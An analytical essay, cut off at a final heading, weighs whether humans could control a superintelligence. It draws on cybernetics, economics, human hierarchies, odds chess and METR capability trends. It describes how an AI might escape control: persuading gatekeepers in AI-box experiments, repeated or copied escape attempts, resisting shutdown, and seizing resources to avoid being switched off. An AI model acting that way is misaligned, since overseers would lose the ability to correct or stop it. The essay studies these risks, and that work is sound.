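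The paradox is aimed only at explicit control, the most literal of Yampolskiy's four types. Against delegated control, he argues that an AI that acted on what people would want if they were wiser would serve some improved future humanity, and the people alive now might find its values unacceptable. For the two types in between, he relies on his trade-off between safety and control, which isn't a proof. A car with some common sense could avoid the paradox by asking its passenger what they meant by "Disobey!"

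### The law of requisite variety

Cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, has a law that does concern a mismatch between controller and controlled. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The Cybernetics Society includes his short version in a collection of his aphorisms: "only variety can destroy variety". *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online summary, gives it as an inequality:

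V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, the number of different states something can take, counted here in bits, so each extra bit doubles the number. D is the set of disturbances, R the regulator's possible responses and E the outcomes. K is the variety that passive protection, such as insulation, absorbs.

Suppose a greenhouse loses between 0 and 7 kilowatts of heat, in whole kilowatts. These eight possible disturbances amount to 3 bits of variety. The heater has two settings, off and 4 kilowatts, which amount to 1 bit. Without insulation, at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of variety remain, or four different outcomes. If the gardener leaves the heater off for losses of 0 to 3 kilowatts and turns it on for losses of 4 to 7, the net loss will be 0, 1, 2 or 3 kilowatts. Keeping the net loss at exactly zero would require a heater with eight settings.

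A human facing a superintelligence looks a lot like the heater with two settings. Yampolskiy cites the law along with Conant and Ashby's theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people can't model a superintelligence and therefore can't control it. One wording of the law, in Principia Cybernetica's dictionary entry *Law of Requisite Variety*, seems to support him because it requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the whole system it regulates.

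But how much variety a controller needs depends on which outcomes matter to it. Ashby writes that people must know what they want before they can discuss regulation. A cat, for example, must keep itself dry, while a fish must keep itself wet. If the plants survive any net loss below 4 kilowatts, the heater with two settings is good enough. Likewise, the guards of a superintelligence need to respond only to whatever would change an outcome they care about, not separately to each of its thoughts.

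The inequality also assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes. Cutting a computer's power violates this assumption, because the computer then does nothing, whatever it was computing before.

The law becomes a real obstacle when each defence works against only one kind of attack. A machine that can keep inventing ways to protect its power supply will eventually find one that its guards cannot counter. A defence must also act in time. Ashby contrasts a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat strikes with a thermostat that reacts only once the water has started to cool. The thermostat can never regulate perfectly, because it responds only to the error it is supposed to prevent. A defence that works this way acts too late if the error is a permanent loss of control.

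Another part of Ashby's book is more encouraging. He describes a controller who chooses the target and a regulator that must obey. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturbances. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees doesn't need to know where the draughts are. A superintelligence could be the regulator and supply nearly all the variety, while people only chose the target. But Ashby assumes that the regulator obeys, and whether a superintelligence would obey is the question in dispute.

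### Uncontrollable by definition

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that nobody needs to investigate the world to settle the question. His ten steps come down to this:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
3. So a human who limited one would be at least as intelligent as it, and it wouldn't be a superintelligence after all.

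The definition covers only how well a mind performs, so it doesn't include the second premise. Rudnick knows that the premise fails for other creatures. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant bite into a leaf high on a tree, where the fungus can grow out of the ant's body and infect more ants. The fungus seems to work through the ant's muscles, and it isn't cleverer than the ant. Rudnick therefore limits the premise to superintelligences and suggests that above some threshold only intelligence can restrain intelligence.

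To support this, he compares control, as Russell does, to an unwinnable board game whose only rules are the laws of physics. He also cites two role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and talked to a gatekeeper by text. Both gatekeepers let him out, although they would have earned $10 by refusing. The experiments are some evidence that a superintelligence would be hard to contain, but an argument that relies on them no longer rests on definitions alone.

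Rudnick considers two counterexamples. An AI might keep a goal that people gave it before it became superintelligent, or agree to a limit. He answers that only "significant" control counts, meaning a limit that people impose and that is certain to last as long as the machine does. A goal doesn't qualify, because the machine might abandon it or a cosmic ray might alter the machine's memory. But by that standard nobody controls anything, since even a still greater intelligence, which Rudnick thinks might control a superintelligence, couldn't rule out every accident.

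Suppose somebody runs a superintelligence on a battery that lasts an hour. People have imposed this limit, and it will hold unless the machine finds more power in time. Whether it can do so depends on the battery, the room and the people nearby, none of which are part of the definition of superintelligence. Rudnick could define a superintelligence as uncontrollable, but then it would be an open question whether anybody could ever create one.

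### Would an AI switch on a stronger AI?

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses an economic model in which the strong can take everything from the weak at no cost. He applies it to Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and turns all available resources into them. His three conditions for a control problem, which Yampolskiy quotes, look like this for an agent of strength s that switches on an AI:

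1. π_A ≠ π_s (their interests differ).
2. x_A > ∫₀ˢ f(z) dz, where x_A is the amount of resources the AI wants and the integral adds up what all agents of strength s or less hold.
3. s_A > s (the AI is stronger).

These conditions don't require the agent to be human. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialized AIs, and that it needs a specialist in gaining power to become more powerful. A paperclip AI starts with no power. It doesn't switch on such a specialist, because the specialist would take its resources and it would then make no paperclips. It may still switch on AIs that do research, because they can't seize anything. The paperclip AI therefore stays weak and has to trade for what it needs, which leaves people no worse off.

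Anyone who thinks that more intelligent agents always escape control should expect a superintelligence to know this too, and to be wary of creating an agent more intelligent than itself. This result is clever but depends heavily on the assumption that an AI can't improve itself directly. Gans acknowledges that if an AI could do so while keeping its original goals, the danger to people would return. He also considers whether an AI might be better than people at giving its helpers the right goals, but doubts that this would be easy. However, an AI might avoid the problem by copying itself, since an exact copy would also want paperclips, so the first condition would fail.

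The model also understates people's power, because Gans doesn't let agents form coalitions to become stronger. An AI that is stronger than each person separately can therefore take everything from all of them. The model leaves out large-scale cooperation, which did much to give humans their power over gorillas.

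## Do less intelligent agents control more intelligent ones today?

Yes, less intelligent people control more intelligent ones all the time, at work, in court and in politics. Geoffrey Hinton often cites the apparent lack of such cases in his arguments. He makes an exception for a baby and its mother, a pair he called "the only model we have" (Fortune, 2025).

*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a newsletter essay, reproduces an exchange in which Hinton poses a harder version of the question. He asks the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for cases of a "much smarter thing" under the control of a "much less smart thing". Kantrowitz answers, "Zero." A boss who employs a slightly cleverer engineer controls a more intelligent agent, but not a much more intelligent one. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, also reports Hinton's view that AI gets harder to control as it gets smarter.

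Ian Leslie complains in his newsletter, The Ruffian, that people in the technology industry use the word "intelligence" too loosely and that Hinton relies heavily on it. His complaint is fair because Hinton's question leaves out what the controller controls and what happens if the more intelligent party refuses.

### Bosses and engineers

The best data on bosses come from the Swedish army, which used to test nearly every man in the country at 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the scores of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with company records for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men ran a company in those years. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. The army scored it from 1 to 9, with each point worth about half a standard deviation.

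| Group | Number of men | Average cognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| All men tested | 1,268,176 | 5.15 |
| Heirs running family firms | 1,494 | 5.73 |
| Chief executives of small companies | 21,937 | 6.02 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 6.66 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 7.11 |
| Chief executives of large companies | 148 | 7.16 |
| Physicians | 9,384 | 7.49 |

The median chief executive of a large company, one with more than $1.3 billion in assets, scored higher than 83% of men, but more than 200,000 men in the sample scored higher than he did. The gap is clearer for small companies, those with assets below about $13 million. A randomly chosen engineer would outscore a randomly chosen chief executive of a small company about two times in three, assuming that both groups' scores follow a bell curve.

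Adams and colleagues didn't compare bosses with their own employees, and a small firm may not attract the best engineers. But the sample included nearly 22,000 small-company bosses, so thousands of them very probably managed someone more intelligent than themselves.

A boss decides what a more intelligent engineer works on, and can cancel a project the engineer loves. An engineer who refuses loses the salary and the use of the company's laboratory. The boss's power comes from property law and control of the payroll, and the heirs in the table got theirs largely by being born into the right family. A boss's power is limited to the job, and a boss who can't follow the engineer's calculations can't tell when they are wrong.

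Intelligence isn't the best predictor of who becomes a chief executive. Army psychologists also interviewed the conscripts and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. This rating had a weight of 58% in the prediction, against 31% for the cognitive score and 12% for height. Adams and colleagues calculated that an extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

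Some very intelligent people may not want to be in charge. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect that many of them can't imagine running a company, because the money doesn't make up for the pressure and uncertainty. A brilliant engineer who doesn't want to run the company is much easier to control than one who does.

### Can a leader be too intelligent?

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Simonton worked out how much more intelligent than a group its leader should be. He assumed that leaders win over people who are less intelligent than they are but close enough to follow what they say, which he took to mean within one standard deviation. They lose the people who are more intelligent and can pick their arguments apart. Suppose a leader is z standard deviations above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below that level. The leader's net support is then

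[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

where the first bracket is the followers and the second is the critics. This is largest when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is 18 IQ points above the average. A leader more intelligent than that loses more followers who can't keep up than he or she gains by silencing critics.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the theory on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses, 2,905 in all, rated the managers anonymously, and 171 of the managers also had a score on a 12-minute intelligence test. On eight of the ten leadership styles that people associate with good leaders, ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The theory had predicted a peak at about 124, within the study's margin of error.

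The fall is less certain than the rise. If the 171 scores followed a bell curve, only about ten managers had an IQ of 128 or more, the level at which Antonakis and colleagues found a clear decline. The study also measured how people perceived the managers rather than what the managers achieved. In a University of Lausanne summary, Antonakis says a very high IQ is less of a problem in strategic jobs, where people judge leaders mainly on results.

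Hinton could point out that the best-rated managers were still more intelligent than the people they managed. But the study gives some reason to doubt that the most intelligent party automatically ends up in charge, at least when it needs people's approval. Relying on this with AI would be risky. Simonton assumed that leaders who simplify their message will sound condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others, but a machine that talks to each person separately doesn't have that problem.

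### Voters, judges and giant organisations

Antonakis and colleagues quote a cynical remark from 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". In a democracy, the crowd can choose who governs. Few voters could set an interest rate or design a vaccine trial, but together they can dismiss the government that appoints the people who do. They control the general direction and leave nearly all the details to others. Their control lasts as long as officials, police and soldiers accept election results, and voters have lost it within days where soldiers have sided with the loser.

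Judges also rule on matters they understand less well than the people in front of them. A judge in a patent case may know far less chemistry than either side's expert, but each expert has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which dominated the country's oil industry. The justices didn't need to know how to run a refinery. The company complied because it needed the courts to protect its property and enforce its contracts. The court's control didn't extend to the fortune of the company's founder, John D. Rockefeller, who owned shares in the successor companies and became even richer as their prices rose.

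In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Bowkis (2025) argues from such cases that Hinton is wrong. Large companies and states combine their members' skills and knowledge, so they can do things no individual can. That makes them agents with superhuman abilities, and some could do enormous damage, for example by starting a war. People have nevertheless managed to steer them, imperfectly but mostly to humanity's benefit. By Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, we can reasonably count a drug company as more intelligent than any of its chemists, because it achieves more goals in more kinds of situations.

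The usual reply is that these organisations are made of humans and run at human speed. At least some of a company's staff understand almost any plan it has, and they can refuse to carry it out, leak it or testify about it. A regulator can hire a company's former employees. Companies also take years to build factories, so a court ruling that takes a year may still come in time.

AI systems lack most of these weaknesses. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, compares a rack of servers to several villages of Einsteins. Unlike human employees, these AIs would have no spouse at home to complain to about what the company was doing.

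This reply seriously weakens Bowkis's comparison, and weakens it further as companies replace staff with AI agents, because that leaves fewer people who can refuse an order.

Bowkis also concedes that people have controlled such organisations only by getting a similarly powerful one to reward or punish them. For example, states impose sanctions on other states, and the European Union passes laws to stop social media companies from spreading misinformation. Bowkis therefore suggests setting AI systems against each other. In one proposal, two equally capable models debate in front of a human judge, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than getting the judge to believe it. Bowkis admits that people may not be able to judge a debate between sufficiently powerful models.

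The proposal is sensible, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Bowkis starts with. Voters and officials still have some control over the European Union when it restrains a company, but if one AI restrains another, people need some reason to trust the first AI.

### Control by force

*'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025) is a pair of letters to the *Guardian* responding to Hinton. Rachel Withers cites philosophers such as Bruno Latour to argue that people have never really been masters of their surroundings. That is mostly a point about influence, since a river that floods a town doesn't control it. George Burt raises slavery and political oppression, which are clear cases of control over people who wanted something else.

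Slaveholders and colonial rulers often claimed that the people under them were less intelligent. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) examines how people have used the idea of intelligence in politics. Such claims helped to justify slavery, but they don't explain how it lasted. There is no good reason to think that slaveholders were born with more ability than the people they enslaved. If ability had the same distribution in both groups, then in about half of all pairings of a slaveholder with an enslaved person, the enslaved person was the more gifted.

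Frederick Douglass, who became one of the most celebrated writers and speakers of his century, spent his first twenty years enslaved in Maryland. His owners could control him without outthinking him because they had whips, armed patrols, courts that treated him as property and neighbours who would report a runaway. Several Southern states also made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, a form of capability control much like stunting an AI. Douglass learned to read anyway, and in 1838 he escaped by train with a free sailor's papers.

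Colonial rulers were outnumbered even more heavily. Around 1900, about a thousand senior officials governed nearly 300 million people in British India. They could do this only because Indian soldiers, police and clerks did most of the work of governing. When enough Indians stopped cooperating, the British could no longer govern the country.

Force can therefore keep people enslaved for generations, even when many of them are more intelligent than their masters. But the guards and patrols were as intelligent as the people they held, and they knew what those people feared. People also can't copy themselves to another continent, as an AI might. Even with these advantages, slaveholders sometimes lost control completely. The revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 led to Haiti's independence in 1804.

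### When the agent knows more

Most people who depend on someone more knowledgeable use a contract instead of force. Economists have studied such arrangements for decades as the principal–agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that, in economists' models, conflicting interests are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to cause trouble. A principal who knows everything the agent knows can in theory write a contract that makes good work worthwhile even for a selfish agent. When the agent knows more, it may unintentionally do something the principal doesn't want, even if both have the same incentives.

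Suppose a homeowner would pay up to $1,000 to have a leak fixed. The repair costs the plumber $100 if the leak is easy to fix and $300 if it is hard. Both are equally likely, and only the plumber can tell which it is.

- If the homeowner offers $100, the plumber accepts only the easy job. The homeowner gains $900 half the time, or $450 on average.
- If the homeowner offers $300, the plumber always accepts, and the homeowner always gains $700.

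So the homeowner should offer $300, and the plumber makes an extra $200 whenever the leak is easy to fix. Economists call this extra an agency rent. The plumber's better knowledge costs the homeowner money, but hiring the plumber is still well worth it.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI would be much the same. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on Overcoming Bias, he responds to Paul Christiano's worry that AI systems could come to seek influence until people lose control. For example, an automated company might run off with its owners' money, or an automated police force might start seizing resources to avoid being switched off. Hanson says this doesn't fit what economists have learned about agency failures, and that the burden of argument is on anyone who thinks AI would be radically different.

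But Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. If AI systems did most of the world's work, ordinary rents could add up to a great deal of wealth and influence. Economists' models measure how much money the agent can keep, but not whether it then uses that money to take more from the principal.

The models also leave out the possibilities that people worry about most. In the example, the homeowner knows that the plumber can only accept or refuse, not copy the house keys. Nearly all principal–agent models assume that the principal knows the agent's options, and most assume that a court will enforce the contract. Very few include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Economists could add key copying to the model, but the burglary would then follow directly from that assumption, and the model wouldn't show how likely it was.

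Hanson is right that knowing less than one's agent usually isn't a serious problem. Patients, for example, often have successful operations despite knowing less than their surgeons. But the models he relies on can't show that this would still be true if the agent could think of options that the principal couldn't.

Other work suggests that the costs would at least rise. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agency costs typically grow as tasks become more complex and agents get more discretion, including on tasks the principal couldn't do. People want advanced AI for such tasks. The law often requires human agents to tell their principals what they know, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI "knows", let alone whether it reports this accurately. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of economists' tools. It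 argues that economists already study the problem posed by AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. They do so in mechanism design, the design of rules that still work when participants are selfish and hide what they know.

Human contracts also rely heavily on laws and customs. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that contracts almost never cover every possibility. A contract for a crop of peas may not mention what happens if the peas are rotten, but a farmer who delivered rotten peas because the contract didn't specify fresh ones would probably lose in court, and would certainly have trouble selling peas the next year. Most farmers know these laws and customs without being told. An AI may know them too, since it has read a great many contracts, but it also needs a reason to follow them.

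### The cat and the emus

Some sceptics question whether more intelligent agents are good at controlling less intelligent ones. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom's book of the same name, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could study feline behaviour for years, but he couldn't make the cat go in if it didn't want to. Einstein could pick up the cat, but he would have to rely on his muscles, and Cegłowski thinks the cat would have a decent chance of staying out.

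His third example is the Australian army's 1932 campaign to help farmers against emus that were destroying their wheat. The soldiers had machine guns, but the emus scattered into small groups, and the army eventually gave up.

MIRI answers that Einstein could get a cat into a carrier without force if he had time to train it with rewards. Hawking could hire somebody to do it, and an AI with an internet connection could also hire people. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they understand language and act on abstract ideas. MIRI adds that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also developed genetic changes that could eventually wipe out a whole mosquito species.

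The emus survived in 1932 mainly because the army used the wrong tools and didn't try very hard. It sent only a few soldiers with two machine guns. In 1934 the government paid hunters a bounty instead, and they claimed it for more than 57,000 emus in six months.

The emus are still a useful warning against assuming that the more intelligent side will win immediately or without equipment. But even if they had won completely, they would only have avoided the Australian army's control, without gaining any control over the army. Cegłowski's examples are relevant to whether people could resist a superintelligence for a while, but much less relevant to whether they could direct it.

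### What the human cases have in common

When less intelligent agents actually control more intelligent ones, several conditions tend to hold: the gap in intelligence is small, the two sides have similar minds, a third party helps enforce the arrangement, and the more intelligent side needs something from its controller. Not every case meets all of these conditions, and the relationship between humans and AI meets some of them for now.

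The advantage that people are most certain to lose is a small gap in intelligence. Engineers are only a little more intelligent than the bosses in the Swedish data, and experts usually know more than a judge only about their own subject. Today's AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A superintelligence would by definition be far better at virtually all of them, so the human cases provide little evidence either way about whether people could control one.

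AI systems have minds only partly like ours. They learned from human writing, so people can give them orders in plain English and read their answers. But a boss also knows roughly what an employee wants, and slave overseers knew how people would respond to whipping. Nobody knows with the same confidence which rewards or threats would work on an AI system.

Outside enforcement exists for AI, but it applies mainly to the companies that build it. A court can order a company to shut down a system, and the company has good reasons to comply, but its staff still have to carry out the shutdown. If the system resists, they need tools that work against it, or another AI that is able and willing to help.

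AI depends on its controllers more than any employee does. An engineer who quits can find another job, while an AI needs chips, electricity and cooling that people own and operate. But the controllers also depend on the AI, as airlines depend on their computers. Plantation owners and colonial officials likewise came to rely on the work of the people they controlled.

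## How much does the size of the gap matter?

In a single contest on equal terms, a modest lead in skill usually wins and a large one almost always does. Controlling an agent is rarely like that, because the controller may have to win thousands of times but often starts with an advantage, as a jailer does by holding the keys. The gap in intelligence between bosses and engineers is too small to tell us much about how these two factors balance. Chess is more useful because players have measured differences in skill for decades and now regularly face programs far stronger than any human.

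### Putting a number on skill

Chess federations rate players by a method that the physicist Arpad Elo developed. If one player's rating is d points below the other's, the weaker player can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Every extra 400 points makes the stronger player's odds ten times better.

| Elo gap | Weaker player's expected score |
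|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

"Much smarter" could describe almost any gap in this table. A player rated 200 points lower will probably lose a long match but still score plenty of points, while one rated 800 points lower may score a single point in a hundred games.

A controller needs to win far more often than a chess player does. To win 99.9% of the time, a controller has to be about 1,200 Elo points ahead. If the machine is 400 points better at the contest, the controller's other advantages must be worth 1,600 points.

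### A thousand attempts

Even 99.9% may not be enough. If a controller stops each escape attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all n of them is pⁿ:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

To have a 90% chance of stopping all thousand attempts, the controller can fail only about once in 9,500 attempts. The premise that a controller must succeed every time is frightening because it requires such a low failure rate.

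But attempts often aren't independent. Suppose a lock has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that any burglar would find, and otherwise can't be broken. It has a 99.9% chance of holding, whether one burglar tries it or a thousand do.

Learning also changes the odds. If the risk per attempt starts at 0.1% and the machine's experience adds another 0.1 percentage points after every hundred attempts, the controller's chance of stopping all thousand attempts falls from 37% to 0.4%. If instead the controller learns and halves the risk after every hundred attempts, the chance rises from 37% to 82% and stays at about that level however long the attempts continue.

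Being able to repair failures helps even more. Suppose people can repair 99 out of every 100 failures of the controller who stops only 99% of attempts. About ten attempts in a thousand will get through, but there is a 90% chance that people can undo all of them. This controller is much safer than one who stops 99.9% and can't repair anything.

The formula also lets the machine keep trying, whereas people might catch it in a failed attempt and switch it off for good. If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance c of failing and getting the machine caught, the chance that it ever gets out is

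s / (s + c)

With s at 0.1% and c at 10%, this comes to about 1%, even if the machine has unlimited time. But developers tend to fix the problem and train another model. After a hundred models, each with a 1% chance of getting out, people would be back to a 37% chance of having stopped them all.

### Starting without a rook

Strong chess players used to give weaker opponents a head start by removing one of their own pieces. Computers now do this for grandmasters. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost a series of blitz games 14–2 to an engine that began every game without a knight.

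The engine was a version of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, specially trained to play a piece down. It also beats grandmasters in slower games. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes 18 games against Aleksandr Lenderman in which each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. The engine won 14, drew two and lost two.

Starting without a rook weakens Leela more. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 slow games against 17 players, from strong club players to international masters, the rank below grandmaster. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. The engine ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen of them at once. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. In all five losses, the human's accuracy score was at least 97%, as measured by another engine.

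With a big enough handicap, the best humans beat a chess engine. In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games against an engine that gives up its queen in exchange for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize with a total score of 20–14.

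Thinking time matters about as much as material. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the engine without a rook won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost nine. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, it plays about 600 points better relative to humans in blitz than in slow games. Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, also did worse with less time when he had an extra knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that he lost six and drew four of his games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the others.

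The Jerusalem report estimates that an international master rated about 2,400 would break even with the rookless engine in slow games. Top engines are rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists. If that rating carried over to games against people, which is doubtful, the rook would make up for a rating gap of about 1,200 points.

A head start can offset a very large gap in skill, but breaking even would be disastrous for a jailer. To hold the engine to one point in a thousand games, the master would need an advantage worth another 1,200 rating points on top of the rook.

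Some chess positions give the weaker player enough of an advantage to beat any opponent. An engine with only its king left will lose to anybody who has a king and a queen and knows the technique, which beginners can learn in an afternoon. A stronger engine would lose too, because it would have no good moves. An AI on a computer with no network connection and nobody to talk to is in much the same position. It is also useless, so people who want something from it have to restore some of its contact with the outside world.

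### What chess leaves out

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that odds chess could be a "tiny analogue" of keeping an AI in a box and making it do research. The essay is pessimistic about that plan, mainly for reasons other than chess. One is that it takes people a great deal of labour to tell whether an AI's research is good or only looks good. Chess players don't have this problem, because both can see the whole board and the rules determine who won.

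The rules of chess also protect the human by preventing the engine from gaining extra pieces or talking its opponent into resigning. An AI agent with internet access might acquire more resources and persuade people to give up control, so a human advantage that looks safe at the start may shrink even if the humans make no mistakes.

In another respect, the results probably exaggerate what skill alone can do. The handicap engines had played over a million games by December 2025, and they improved a lot when their developers replaced a general-purpose network with one trained to play a piece down. An AI facing defences it had never tested wouldn't have that kind of practice, though it would know a good deal about its human opponents from their writing.

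### Is there one scale?

Elo ratings work in chess because results are fairly consistent. If Anna usually beats Ben and Ben usually beats Clara, Anna will usually beat Clara. Many contests lack this consistency. Three programs that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively would all end up with the same rating, so Elo would predict an even match between any two of them, yet one would win every time. The size of a gap also depends on the game. Guessing coin tosses involves no skill, so nobody can be 400 points better at it than anyone else.

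Tests of AI have a related problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A small increase in score might reflect a large increase in ability or almost none.

AI abilities are also very uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests for its researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the tests useful, though the newest models came closer than those from a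 year earlier.

This unevenness offers some protection against plans that need many different skills, because a model's weakest skill can ruin the plan. It offers much less against plans that need only programming and hacking, where the models are strongest.

Factors other than intelligence also limit what an agent can do. Small errors in weather measurements grow until they swamp the forecast, so even a far better forecaster using the same weather stations couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years requires waiting five years or finding a good substitute for waiting. Carrying out a plan to open a valve requires a hand or a motor to turn it.

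### Intelligence and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, builds a broader case on such limits. It argues that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence is a poor proxy for it. Modern humans have no better brains than their prehistoric ancestors, but better technology makes them far more powerful. The evidence about apes and toddlers also supports this view.

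If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a more capable AI doesn't automatically become more powerful, because people decide which accounts, tools and machines it can use. They therefore focus more on limiting an AI's power than its capability, and favour ordinary engineering precautions, such as giving a system only the access it needs and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it misbehaves.

This is good advice, and it gives engineers something definite to do. Its weakness is that skill can turn into power over time. In the Jerusalem games, the engine started with too little material to win, but it made the position so complicated that its opponents gradually gave the material back. An AI could gain power by finding a software flaw, earning money or persuading someone to help it, all of which depend on skill.

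People may also give AI systems power voluntarily. A company gets more use from an assistant that can read its email, and more still from one that can also send payments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be slow and careful about granting such access where mistakes could do serious harm. That may be true of hospitals and nuclear plants, but many businesses would lose less from a mistake than the rest of the world would.

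### Speed and numbers

An AI that was no better than a good engineer at any single task could still have large advantages. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. An agent that worked five times as fast, day and night, would do 21 forty-hour weeks of work in one week, and ten thousand copies would do more than 4,000 years of work in the same time.

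Copies also make repeated attempts a bigger problem. A thousand copies trying once each could make as many attempts in a day as a single prisoner could make in years. These attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because copies share blind spots. But copies can divide up the possibilities and tell one another what worked, without the meetings and misunderstandings that slow down a human organisation.

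Having time to think helped the humans in Jerusalem a great deal, and a faster AI takes that advantage away. A supervisor who must approve hundreds of actions an hour, rather than study one proposal for a week, is like a chess player who has an extra rook but must play blitz. People can use AI systems as supervisors, since these are fast too, but in experiments where weaker models oversee stronger ones, oversight generally gets less reliable as the capability gap grows.

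### How fast is measured ability rising?

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so an AI with a two-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes an expert two hours.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is slightly more than a threefold increase each year. The best model's horizon was then about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person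 about a working week.

Independent analysis has found the trend more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, models' horizons would grow by that factor in a little over four months.

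Horizons don't convert neatly into Elo points, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon also compares an AI with a person doing the same task, not with a person trying to stop it.

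The trend is clearest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks the difference is enormous. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. According to Faisal, the companies' horizons in Naam's analysis are about 16 and nine minutes.

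Naam's figures are reassuring for human control because they suggest that an AI's long plans would often fail. If a plan has 20 steps and the AI has an 80% chance of completing each one, the whole plan works about 1% of the time. This protection could disappear quickly, though, because at 99% per step the same plan would work 82% of the time.

The figures are less reassuring about short plans that an AI can retry. An employee who failed at four jobs out of five would be fired, but a burglar with the same failure rate will eventually get into a house if he isn't caught first. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the AI caught, an AI that keeps trying until one or the other happens will succeed two times out of three.

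### Stopping a machine in September 2026

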